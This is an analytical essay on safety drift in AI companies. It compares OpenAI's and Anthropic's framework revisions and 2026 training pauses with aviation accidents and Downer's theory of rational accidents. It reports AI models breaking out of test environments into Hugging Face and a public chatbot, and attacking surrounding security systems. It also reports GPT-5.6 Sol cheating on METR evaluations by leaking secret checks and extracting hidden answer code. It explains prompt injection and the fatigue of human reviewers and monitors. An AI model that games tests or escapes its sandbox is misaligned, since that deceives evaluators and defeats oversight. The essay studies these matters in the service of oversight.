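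The direction of a change can mislead too, because a company sometimes drops a rule after learning that it was useless. New laws also cause changes that reflect neither drift nor learning. In May 2026, for example, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices matched legal requirements in California and the European Union.

Barkett and colleagues wrote their predictions after the best-known revisions had already happened, so the revisions of April 2025 and February 2026 can illustrate the test but cannot count as successful predictions.

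### OpenAI's revision of April 2025

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and the second on 15 April 2025. The framework covers only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tests each important model for the dangers it calls "tracked". The main changes are listed below, with the reasons given in the framework and in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).

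| Change | Direction | OpenAI's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on safeguards join the reports on capabilities | stricter | safety will depend more and more on real safeguards |
| Self-improvement stays tracked, but long-range autonomy and self-replication move to a research list | partly looser | the threat models for the other two are not mature enough |
| Nuclear and radiological risks move to the research list | looser | a weapon needs scarce material and classified knowledge |
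| Persuasion leaves the framework | looser | it does not fit the definition of severe harm |
| Automated tests become central, with occasional deeper studies | unclear | OpenAI releases models more often |
| OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones | looser | the rival's model would already have raised the risk |

More of these changes loosen the rules than tighten them, but counting them is misleading because they differ in importance. Moving nuclear weapons to the research list probably matters little if uranium is the main obstacle to building them. The switch to automated tests could matter a great deal because it affects every release. The company with the refund agent made a similar change when it dropped its month-long trial, but OpenAI kept the deeper studies to check whether the automated tests were still valid.

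OpenAI's general reasons are also mixed. It wrote that its models would soon be capable of severe harm and that a year of experience had clarified how to approach the risks. Both reasons are information about safety. It also cited more frequent releases, which is closer to production pressure. Finally, it mentioned the growing number of AI developers, but concluded from this only that companies should share more of their safety work.

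The provision on rivals fits the drift hypothesis best, and Fortune (2025) reported criticism of it. To use the provision, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that a rival has released such a model, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

These conditions prevent the worst version of a race to the bottom. If two companies both followed the rule, each would have to keep its safeguards stronger than the other's, so neither could lower them first. But a third company that ignored the rule could lead both to lower theirs. If OpenAI's safeguards scored 100 and a careless rival's scored 60, OpenAI could go down to 61, provided it judged that the overall risk would not rise much. If the rival later dropped to 40, OpenAI could go down to 41. The baseline moves as it did in the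 Alaska Airlines case, except that it is a competitor's current practice rather than the company's own. OpenAI would at least have to announce publicly that it had used the provision.

### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the original version, introduced in September 2023, as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks "below acceptable levels".

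Later revisions tightened the policy in some places and loosened it in others. According to Anthropic, version 2.1, in March 2025, added a threshold for models that could substantially help state programmes develop weapons such as biological or nuclear ones, and split the threshold for automated AI research into two levels. Version 2.2, six weeks later, seems to have widened the range of insiders whom the company's security standard did not have to stop. Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

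Version 3.0, in February 2026, changed much more. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also has an appendix on commitments related to competitors, which remained in version 3.4 when that took effect in July.

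Anthropic (2026) said it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy because of what it had learned in more than two years about the policy's benefits and shortcomings. According to *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*, one lesson was that capability thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous" than the company expected.

That is new safety information, but it does not support dropping the pledge, because a danger that is harder to see than expected is a reason for more caution. A better argument for the change is that if a careful company pauses while careless ones continue, the careless ones may end up with the most capable models. This could well be true, but it is an argument about competitors, so the change counts towards drift by Barkett and colleagues' test.

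The change is less clearly a case of normalization of deviance. The engineers and managers Vaughan studied had stopped seeing the damaged seals as a deviation, whereas Anthropic knew it was giving up a commitment and published the new text. Barkett and colleagues contrast normalization with the "amoral calculator" model, in which managers knowingly weigh safety against other benefits. Anthropic's open decision to make a pause depend on competitors is closer to a calculation, though not necessarily an amoral one. Rasmussen's model fits better than Vaughan's because it requires only pressure, not that people fail to notice what they are giving up.

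Critics noticed the loss of Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop, which *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* lists among Nathan Calvin's complaints. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered with a list of decisions in which the company had given something up, including delaying its Mythos model and strictly filtering biological content.

Version 3.0 also made drift easier to see by requiring Anthropic to publish a roadmap of safety goals and risk reports, with rules for outside review of the reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists the policy changes since the previous report, including new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the original wording of goals that the company has completed or changed. One goal was to build an internal method that finds ways around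 its chemical and biological weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its public bounty programme combined. Anthropic reported that it had met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. The company assessed its own result, but readers can compare that result with the original goal, whereas nobody at Alaska Airlines compared the greasing interval with the original one.

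### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, the company stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited way to run code and then reviewed the remaining work case by case. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that a new model, Astra, had reached "Critical", the highest level in the company's framework. A model at this level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

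OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on scored tasks, for the latest models the company meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. According to Fortune (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety.

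OpenAI's 2025 framework had committed the company to halt development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI wrote this rule before it was under pressure, and it slowed down when the rule required an expensive halt. That is good evidence against a simple story of drift, but it would be stronger if the break-in had not happened a few weeks earlier, since nobody can tell how much the rule would have achieved alone. OpenAI told reporters that the new measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

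The halt was also partial, since some Astra training and tests met the new security requirements, which OpenAI itself had set, and were allowed to continue. In 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework again before any model became Critical, but it was still rewriting the framework when Astra reached that level.

One of OpenAI's new rules reverses the burden of proof that Barkett and colleagues complain about. When the monitoring software detects that a model has probably crossed an important security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, whereas at NASA on the evening before the Challenger launch, doubt was not enough to stop the launch.

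OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. One of the reasons it gave was a test that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. The earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56 per cent of the tests, while Astra never did. The decision to resume therefore followed new safety information, as the learning hypothesis predicts, although OpenAI both produced that information and judged whether it was good enough.

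In September, after the restart, the Associated Press reported another pause in the training of OpenAI's latest models. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch, links the pause to several incidents, including one in which an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task. OpenAI said the pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards.

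By November the requirements had become stricter again. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described training the company's most advanced models without live internet access and monitoring every internal use of them that involved tools. The company now asked for "safety cases", structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It also named GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it had held back to allow more time to meet its safety standards.

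Anthropic at first took a different position. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), it said in mid-August that its most capable models would not require a pause if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed. But on 31 August it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

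Later in the year Anthropic went further. It postponed the first stage of training for its next major model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, but the company had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. He called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

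Anthropic delayed its training after dropping its pledge to pause, while OpenAI kept a rule about halting but applied it only in part. A researcher who looked only at the two companies' written policies would have missed this. What a company gives up is better evidence of its priorities than the wording of its policies, but a voluntary delay gives outsiders less to rely on because the company can decide differently next time.

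The pauses do not refute the theory of drift. Rasmussen expected safety campaigns to work for as long as they last, and NASA became more careful after Challenger but still lost Columbia 17 years later. A better test will be whether the expensive precautions remain in place after a year without incidents. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it monitors. If the company later checked only one run in ten, as the sellers of the refund agent did with conversations, that added cost would fall to about 2 per cent, and there might be no other visible change for a long time.

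### Users who let agents do more

Drift can also happen at the firms that use AI. The security researcher Johann Rehberger argued this in a 2025 essay, also called *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, which Willison (2025) quotes at length. His main concern is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI model will read, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them.

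Models do not reliably follow their owners' instructions, especially when an attacker is involved. Yet firms increasingly let a model's output trigger important actions. This usually goes well, and firms gradually relax or skip human review because "it worked last time". In Rehberger's words, they "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

A simple calculation shows how large the confusion can be. Suppose that an agent has handled 100,000 emails without a successful attack. If every email had been an attempt, the firm could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 3 attacks in 100,000 would succeed. But suppose only ten of the emails contained an attack. Then the same record is compatible with a success rate of up to 26 per cent, because

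(1 − 0.26)¹⁰ ≈ 0.05

The other 99,990 emails provide no evidence about the agent's resistance to attack. The firm usually does not know which case it is in, because it cannot count attacks it did not notice.

Attackers also make this kind of drift more dangerous than NASA's. A criminal may well wait to strike until many firms have given their agents access to payments, whereas the cold weather on the morning of the shuttle launch had nothing to do with how confident the managers had become. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, had long worried that nobody would take prompt injection seriously until it caused economic harm large enough to make headlines.

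Because people's time is limited, a firm that has measured an agent's errors may still reasonably stop checking its easiest tasks. A firm is learning if it reduces review because controlled attacks on its agent have failed, but drifting if it does so because the approvals have become tedious.

### Does human review wear out?

Eric Brandwine, a senior engineer at Amazon Security, believes that human approval fails quickly because people stop paying attention. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* reports that Google, Microsoft and IBM agree. His view fits Maas's account of the Patriot crews who approved even wrong requests out of habit, but it is a practitioner's judgement, not a measurement. All four companies also sell AI services and would benefit if customers accepted less human review.

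An approval rate can rise because the agent has improved, not only because people have stopped paying attention. Suppose that staff approve 90 of an agent's 100 actions in January and 98 of 100 in June. If the agent's bad actions fell from ten to two, the staff may have caught every one in both months. If the agent still attempted ten in June, at least eight got through.

A firm could test whether approvals are rising because the agent has improved or because reviewers are paying less attention. It could plant harmless but clearly wrong requests among the real ones and count how many the reviewers reject in their first and thirtieth weeks. If the rejection rate fell for planted requests of equal difficulty, that would be direct evidence of declining attention. If it held steady while approvals of real requests rose, the agent would probably have improved. The reviewers must not be able to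 recognise the planted requests, or they will stay alert only for those.

People may stay more attentive if they are asked to approve fewer actions. For Astra, OpenAI uses software that monitors for unauthorised behaviour and stops suspicious tasks. Users of ChatGPT or OpenAI's programming tool, Codex, may then have to review the action before the task continues. The company admits that this will sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

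Such interruptions can produce the same habit, because dangerous actions are rare. Suppose one task in 10,000 is dangerous, and the software catches 90 per cent of those but also stops 1 per cent of harmless tasks. In 10,000 tasks it will stop about 100 harmless ones and, on average, 0.9 dangerous ones, which is about 110 false alarms for every real one. A user would be right to approve nearly every time, and may have been clicking "continue" for months before a real alarm appears.

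## Rational accidents and the limits of testing

Every safety test assumes that its conditions resemble the real ones. Downer's theory of rational accidents starts from the fact that nobody can fully check this assumption. For example, a firm might plant wrong requests among real ones to see whether its reviewers still pay attention. It has to assume that the planted requests resemble the dangerous ones it hopes to catch.

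Downer's opening example is a common soil bacterium that helps plants rot. In the late 1990s a German biotech company added a gene that made it turn plant waste into alcohol. Farmers could sell the alcohol and use the leftover sludge as fertiliser. Researchers at the University of Oregon noticed that the sludge still contained live bacteria, and added some to soil in which wheat was growing. The wheat died within two weeks because the new bacterium interacted with other microbes in the soil. Downer points out that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tested such organisms in sterile soil, with no other microbes, so its tests would have missed the danger.

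Scientists dispute how close this came to a disaster. The lead researcher, Elaine Ingham, told a New Zealand inquiry in 2001 that the EPA had already approved field trials. She later withdrew that claim and accepted that her fears of a worldwide spread went beyond her observations. Even so, the tests had a real weakness, because the agency's methods suited chemicals better than living things. Its staff could have followed every rule and still approved the trials.

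### How a rigorous test can mislead

Downer's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A safety test is reliable only if it resembles real use in every way that affects the result.
2. The number of things that might affect the result has no limit, but testers can control only some of them.
3. Testers therefore have to judge which ones matter, and they rely on theories that rest on earlier tests.
4. If one of those theories is false, it may have misled both the people who designed the technology and the people who tested it.
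5. Some accidents will therefore follow from beliefs that engineers had good reasons to hold.

Philosophers call the difficulty of knowing which factors matter the "problem of relevance". It is easier to manage when a researcher compares the strength of two metals, because the aim is to exclude moisture, impurities and anything else that might distort the comparison. A safety tester has to include all those factors and leave out only the hazard itself, for example by flying a new aircraft without passengers.

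The fourth step explains why testing so often fails to expose design mistakes. If the designers and testers share a false belief, the same belief that makes the technology unsafe also lets it pass the tests.

Downer takes these ideas from philosophers and sociologists of science, who argue that evidence never settles a question without some prior assumptions. He does not conclude that one opinion is as good as another. Engineers' knowledge may be much better than any alternative and still contain errors that nobody can find in advance.

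He also gives a shorter version of the argument. Some accidents result from false beliefs, and even the best-founded beliefs are uncertain, so accidents of this kind must exist. Strictly, this does not follow, because every false belief that ever caused an accident might have been a careless one. The conclusion becomes plausible when one considers how many beliefs a design depends on. Suppose that an aircraft's design rests on 10,000 separate assumptions, each 99.99 per cent certain. The chance that all of them are true is

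0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

On average, such a design contains one false assumption that nobody had reason to doubt. Most such assumptions are probably harmless, and Downer's argument does not show how many are dangerous. Similarly, Perrow could not say how many combinations of failures were dangerous.

Downer called these failures "epistemic accidents" in his earlier work, including *737-Cabriolet*, the journal version of his argument about the Aloha flight. In *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer gives two reasons for the newer term, "rational accidents". The engineers' false belief was rational, and it is also rational to expect such accidents. Both terms describe the same mechanism, but the newer one adds a warning to anybody whose plans depend on a technology never failing. Calling an accident rational does not mean that taking the risk was wise,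 since a company could have excellent reasons to believe that its reactor is safe and still be wrong to build it beside a city.

### Aloha Airlines Flight 243

Boeing's engineers expected that the skin of a 737 might tear, so they divided it into panels 10 inches square, bordered by straps that would redirect a crack. A torn panel would flap open and let the air out without endangering the aircraft. They allowed for tears of up to 40 inches because the worst damage they foresaw was a broken engine blade slicing through the skin.

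Downer describes how thoroughly Boeing tested this design. Engineers drove two 15-inch blades into a pressurised section of fuselage, and the skin flapped open as planned. They also pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, to imitate the strain of takeoffs and landings for twice the aircraft's intended life, and found no major cracks. When some 737s in service approached that intended life, Boeing bought an old one and tested it too. In every test, the results matched the calculations.

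The Aloha Airlines 737 that broke open over Hawaii on 28 April 1988 was 19 years old. It had made about 89,680 flights, roughly 13 a day, according to *89,680 Cycles* (Tim, 2026). That was more than the 75,000 it was designed for, but only 60 per cent of the number the test fuselage had survived.

The test fuselage was new and stood in a dry laboratory, whereas the Aloha aircraft had spent its life in warm, salty air. The Aloha aircraft also had a manufacturing fault. Boeing joined the overlapping sheets of its early 737s with an adhesive tape that workers had to keep cold until it was in place. The joint was weaker if the tape was so cold that it gathered moisture, or if it warmed up too soon and the glue began to set early. In the Aloha aircraft, salt water got between the sheets, corroded them and forced them apart, which put extra strain on the rivets. Tiny cracks formed around a whole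 row of rivet holes, then suddenly joined into a single crack longer than 40 inches, which the straps could not stop. A flight attendant, Clarabelle Lansing, fell to her death, but the pilots landed the aircraft.

The old 737 that Boeing had retested could not have revealed this, because its sheets were properly joined and it had not flown in Hawaii. Downer argues that a fully representative test would have needed decades, hundreds of aircraft and every possible manufacturing fault. That is true of a test designed to catch everything, but a test of one badly glued panel in salt water seems quite feasible. The industry already knew that some early 737s had faults that made the skin crack. But the engineers had no reason to think this urgent, because they believed cracks grew slowly enough for routine inspections to find them.

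That belief weakened two defences. Inspections would work only if cracks took a long time to become dangerous, and the straps would work only if a tear started in one place. Both failed when a row of small cracks suddenly joined up. Anyone who treated the inspections and the straps as independent safeguards would have greatly underestimated the risk.

The NTSB was less forgiving than Downer. According to the FAA's *Boeing 737-200*, it concluded that the probable cause was the airline's maintenance programme failing to detect the separated sheets and the fatigue damage. The airline protested that it had followed the FAA's rules and that its maintenance was typical of the industry. Downer considers it significant that the report led to few penalties, if any, but regulators can be lenient for many reasons.

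The NTSB's explanation is about why the aircraft was still flying with cracks in it, and Downer's is about why the cracks did so much damage. Both can be right. If the mechanics could have found the damage, better maintenance would have prevented the accident, even though nobody understood how dangerous the cracks were. The accident may therefore have been avoidable, although the false belief was reasonable. Downer says he uses Aloha to illustrate his theory, not to prove it.

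### Rational and normal accidents compared

In Perrow's terms, Aloha was a component failure accident, because one major part failed from a known cause. Perrow thought that well-run organisations could in principle prevent accidents like that. Downer disagrees, since a single false belief can cause one even if everybody is careful. In the same 2010 paper, he compares the two kinds of accident. Neither can be foreseen, in his view, but they differ in other ways:

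| | Normal accident | Rational accident |
|---|---|---|
| **Cause** | several small failures that combine by chance | sometimes a single false belief |
| **Most likely in** | complex, tightly coupled systems | highly innovative systems |
| **Will it happen again?** | almost never in the same form | probably, until engineers correct the belief |
| **What it teaches** | little about the parts that failed | that a theory or a test was wrong |

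The de Havilland Comet, an early British jet airliner, had the same accident twice. Its square windows concentrated stress at their corners, and metal fatigue destroyed one aircraft in 1954. The wreck lay under water, and investigators could not work out the cause before a second Comet was lost in the same way a few months later. Airliners have had rounded windows ever since.

Perrow thought that the aviation industry's use of exotic materials helped make aircraft safer, but Downer regards any new material as a risk because engineers know less about how it will age. A fuselage panel made of a new composite is neither complex nor tightly coupled, so there is no reason under Perrow's theory to consider it dangerous.

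The contrast is less sharp in practice, because parts of a normal accident can repeat and engineers can learn from them. Downer writes that the exact combination of failures at Three Mile Island might not recur in ten thousand years, but a stuck relief valve and the same operator mistake had already occurred together at Davis-Besse eighteen months earlier.

People also do not always learn from a rational accident. In a footnote to a draft of his 2019 chapter, Downer admits that he only assumed the EPA stopped using sterile soil after the Oregon study. If it did not, another bacterium could expose the same weakness. By his definition, that accident would not be rational, because the agency would already have had the knowledge to prevent it.

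### A billion hours without failure

Downer uses the phrase "march of nines" for the growing difficulty of making a machine more reliable. If a machine works 99.99 per cent of the time, it fails about once in 10,000 hours, so its engineers must understand the conditions that arise in 10,000 hours of use. To add another nine, they must understand conditions that are ten times as rare. The accident record suggests that the critical systems of jetliners fail less than once in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

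No manufacturer could show this by testing before an aircraft enters service. If a machine has a constant failure rate of one in a billion hours, the chance that it runs for three billion hours without failing is

e⁻³ ≈ 0.05

A manufacturer needs about three billion hours without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is no worse than one failure per billion hours. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take about 340 years to accumulate those hours. If one failure occurred during the test, the manufacturer would need about 4.7 billion hours in total.

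A machine that only just meets the standard would also have a 95 per cent chance of failing the test, because a single failure is enough to reject it. To have a 90 per cent chance of passing, a machine would have to average only one failure in about 28 billion hours. A shorter test of 10,000 hours without a failure supports a claim of no more than one failure in about 3,300 hours, which is 300,000 times the failure rate the standard allows.

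All of this assumes that an hour of testing is as demanding as an hour of real use. Even three billion hours of testing would therefore not solve the problem of relevance.

Instead of testing the whole machine for that long, engineers often rely on redundancy. If an aircraft has three independent sets of controls, and each fails once in 1,000 hours, the chance that all three fail in the same hour is one in a billion. Testing each set for a failure rate of one in 1,000 hours takes only about 3,000 hours. But this shortcut works only if the three sets are independent, which is very hard to establish. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, argues that ambiguities in regulators' ideas about redundancy lead to imperfect predictions of how well it works.

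A calculation can also be wrong as a whole. Suppose that engineers calculate a failure rate of one in a billion hours, but there is a 1 per cent chance that they have overlooked something that makes the true rate one in 100,000. The average of the two possibilities, weighted by their chances, is

0.99 × 1/1,000,000,000 + 0.01 × 1/100,000 ≈ 1/10,000,000

That is a hundred times the calculated rate, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the engineers are mistaken. Adding a fourth set of controls to the calculation would make almost no difference.

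Engineers can also rely on safety margins, which work well when the engineers have underestimated a stress they know about. Boeing left a generous margin by putting a test fuselage through twice the intended number of flights, but this did not protect the Aloha aircraft because the engineers had not accounted for corrosion between badly glued sheets. Still, a margin can help against dangers that nobody has thought of. The Aloha 737 held together long enough to land without part of its roof, although nobody had designed it to do so.

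A better reply to Downer is that testers can use well-established physics to rule out most factors as irrelevant, so they do not have to consider an unlimited list one at a time. Downer would answer that physics also rests on tests, but some theories have survived so many different tests that doubting them is seldom useful. The theory of metal fatigue was less reliable. It predicted fatigue fairly well in simple pieces of metal in a laboratory, but engineers admitted that their best calculations for a real aircraft were little more than informed guesses. The problem of relevance is therefore much more serious in fields with weaker theories.

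### The aviation paradox

If tests and calculations cannot deliver such reliability, it is surprising that jetliners have it. Downer calls this the aviation paradox. It is partly explained by the fact that a machine can be safer than anybody can prove. But that does not explain why regulators' approvals of new jetliners, given before the aircraft have carried passengers, have mostly turned out well.

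Downer's explanation is that the aviation industry learned from use. Engineers measured and calculated what they could, then spent decades finding the remaining errors by studying accidents and near misses. This was slow and expensive, and companies had to accept findings that they were at fault. The head of the FAA told Congress in 1980 that understanding aircraft was "a fifty-, sixty- or seventy-year process".

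A simple calculation gives a similar result. If 20,000 jetliners each fly 3,000 hours a year, together they fly 60 million hours a year and need 50 years to reach three billion hours.

But those hours count as evidence about a new aircraft only if it resembles the old ones. Manufacturers have therefore kept their designs alike and delayed or given up attractive new ideas, a practice Downer calls innovative restraint. For example, they were very slow to replace aluminium with composites because they would have lost decades of knowledge about how aluminium sheets age and crack. The mailing-list discussion *How to De-Bollocks Cryptography?* (Chkoreff, 2024) quotes a review of Downer's book from *MIT Technology Review*. The reviewer considers restraint perhaps the most interesting and counterintuitive part of the explanation, and says the industry has built versions of essentially the same jetliner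 for 70 years.

Engineers learned from the Aloha accident to rely less on a predicted safe life for the fuselage and to pay more attention to how cracks grow and how much damage the structure can tolerate. Fear of Landing's *Aloha Air 243 Becomes Relevant Thirty Years Later* (2018) suggests that the accident may have changed aircraft maintenance more than any other. According to Downer, no similar accident has happened since. The lesson was useful because thousands of other aircraft had similar aluminium skins.

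Downer doubts that other dangerous technologies can copy this success. Four hundred nuclear reactors running without a break would need 285 years to accumulate a billion hours of operation, and their designs would presumably change in that time. The public would also have to tolerate the accidents from which the engineers learned. Downer stresses that aviation's safety came out of a long and painful history, which engineers working on a new technology do not have.

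There is good evidence that the aviation industry learned from accidents, since investigators documented what went wrong with the Comet and the Aloha 737 and what manufacturers changed afterwards. The evidence that innovative restraint made aircraft safer is weaker. Engines, navigation, pilot training and air traffic control were all improving over the same period, and no comparable industry studied its accidents as closely while changing its designs freely. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the improvement in safety came from restraint.

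Downer recognises that restraint also has a drawback. If safety depends on lessons from past failures, and those lessons lose their value when the design changes, an old design becomes difficult to replace. A better design might be more dangerous for its first twenty years because nobody has experience flying it, and a cautious industry might never find out how good that design could become.

### Does the 737 MAX fit?

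The Boeing 737 MAX looks like a counterexample to innovative restraint, because two of the aircraft crashed even though few manufacturers have ever had more experience with a design than Boeing had with the 737. The Ford School at the University of Michigan describes the MAX as the fourth generation of an aircraft that Boeing introduced in 1967.

The MAX was less similar to its predecessors than its name suggests, and Boeing could not learn from its long experience with older 737s how the new nose-down software would behave. According to the Ford School, the FAA reviewed existing technology less strictly and treated new 737s as largely the same as those it had already approved. A manufacturer therefore had a commercial reason, apart from safety, to keep the family name and present a changed aircraft as an old one. Outsiders can easily mistake this for restraint in changing the design.

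Downer recognises that regulators can demand more scrutiny for a new design than for a "light modification", but can never define exactly what a light modification is. They therefore depend on the company's judgement, and so on its character. The subtitle of an earlier paper, *Watching the Watchmaker* (Downer, 2009), calls the FAA's approach "regulating the social in lieu of the technical". This approach depends on how well the regulator judges whom to trust.

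Downer blames the MAX crashes on "avoidable design shortcomings" and does not regard them as rational accidents. He suspects that Boeing's culture had changed as business graduates gained influence over engineers. He sees another sign of this in a January 2024 accident, when a panel filling an unused doorway broke out of a MAX 9 climbing away from Portland. Early reports indicated that somebody had failed to fit the bolts. Downer found this more worrying than a complicated failure would have been, because fitting bolts is among the easiest parts of making an aircraft reliable.

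Testimony published by the Senate Commerce Committee alleges that Boeing refused to change the design when FAA safety engineers found deficiencies before approval. It also alleges that managers did not tell the FAA about a software error that disabled a warning of sensor disagreement. If these allegations are true, people at Boeing knew about some of the problems, so they cannot claim to have held a reasonable but false belief.

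The same statement accuses Boeing of failing to properly validate the emergency procedures it proposed after the first crash. Boeing had clear warning by then, so the second crash would have been avoidable even if the first was a rational accident.

Perrow's theory explains a part of the 737 MAX crashes that Downer's leaves out. The pilots faced an unfamiliar interaction and had little time to understand it, much like the operators at Three Mile Island. *737 MAX Ungrounding* (DSHR's Blog, 2020) quotes the aviation analyst Bjorn Fehrm on what happened when the FAA and Boeing recreated the crashes in simulators. One faulty sensor set off a cascade of alerts. On the affected side, a device that shakes the pilot's controls to warn of a stall started at take-off and never stopped, although the aircraft was flying at the correct speed.

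Downer's account is consistent with the case of the MAX, but it risks becoming impossible to disprove. If a familiar design flies safely, he can credit restraint, and if it crashes, he can say that the company had lost the right culture. He has independent support in this case, because engineers already knew why they should not depend on one sensor. His wider claim about Boeing's culture is harder to check, since much of the evidence for it comes from the accidents it is meant to explain. Downer warns against drawing large conclusions from so few cases.

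### When is a false belief reasonable?

Downer expects that some companies will try to excuse disasters they caused by calling them rational accidents. He answers that many accidents, perhaps most, result from organisational errors, and that the existence of blameless accidents does not show that any particular accident was blameless. He also points out that nobody punishes scientists when new evidence overturns their ideas about cancer. But he offers no rule for telling reasonable mistakes from culpable ones, and says that separating them will be very difficult.

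Downer uses Fukushima as an example of a rational accident, though he doubts that it fully qualifies. In March 2011 a tsunami overwhelmed the Japanese nuclear plant's flood defences and the reactors failed. The defences worked as designed, but the designers had underestimated the largest tsunami that could reach the plant because they had underestimated the largest earthquake that could occur off the coast. According to Downer, their estimate reflected the best seismology of the time. Regulators assessed the defences with models based on the same estimate, so they could not discover the mistake.

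In a footnote, however, Downer cites a 2011 article by Nöggerath, Geller and Gusiakov as grounds for thinking that the plant no longer reflected the best seismology when the tsunami came. The belief may have been reasonable when engineers designed the plant and unreasonable decades later. Downer says the answer depends on whether people expect operators to redesign and rebuild nuclear plants whenever the science changes, even while scientists are arguing about it.

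But an operator does not need to wait for scientists to agree. Suppose new research suggests a 10 per cent chance that tsunamis higher than the sea wall arrive once in 1,000 years on average, and that otherwise they are impossible. The risk in any one year is then 1 in 10,000. Downer puts the possible cost of a reactor accident at over a trillion dollars, which makes the expected loss about $100 million a year. An operator could reasonably be 90 per cent confident that the old estimate was right and still be negligent if it refused to spend $10 million a year on a precaution that would prevent most of the damage.

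## What tests of AI systems can and cannot show

In Downer's account, aviation engineers had four advantages: fairly representative tests, long service histories, stable designs and accidents they could study. The more of these advantages AI developers share, the more people can trust a safety test of an AI model.

Downer's own research includes AI. The University of Bristol page *Professor John Downer* lists projects on transparency rules for AI and on autonomous systems whose functions change over time. According to the second project's description, existing regulation assumes a nearly fixed design. But none of the recent publications listed there has a title that suggests it applies rational accidents to AI. Applying his four conditions to AI models therefore extends his argument, and he might not accept every part of the extension.

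### One model, three results

In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its "50% time horizon". This is the length of task at which a model succeeds on half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its trial submissions that revealed information about the secret checks. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depends heavily on what METR does with such attempts:

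| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| counted as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| counted as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

The middle interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, because leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, so there were few long tasks to begin with. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

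More data would narrow the intervals, but which row to use would still depend on the question. A manager who wants to know how much honest work the model can do should use the first row. Someone worried about what the model could do if it ignored its instructions should count at least some of the cheating as skill. In Downer's terms, the rule for scoring cheating is part of the theory behind METR's test, and changing that rule multiplies the result by about 24.

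METR still concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research. It relied on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That was reasonable, but a trend is least reliable for a model that departs from it. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

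### Errors in the answer key

A test can also mark correct answers as wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used set of 500 programming problems taken from real software projects. A model writes a fix for a program, and automatic checks test whether it works. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4 per cent of these had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer usefully measured coding ability.

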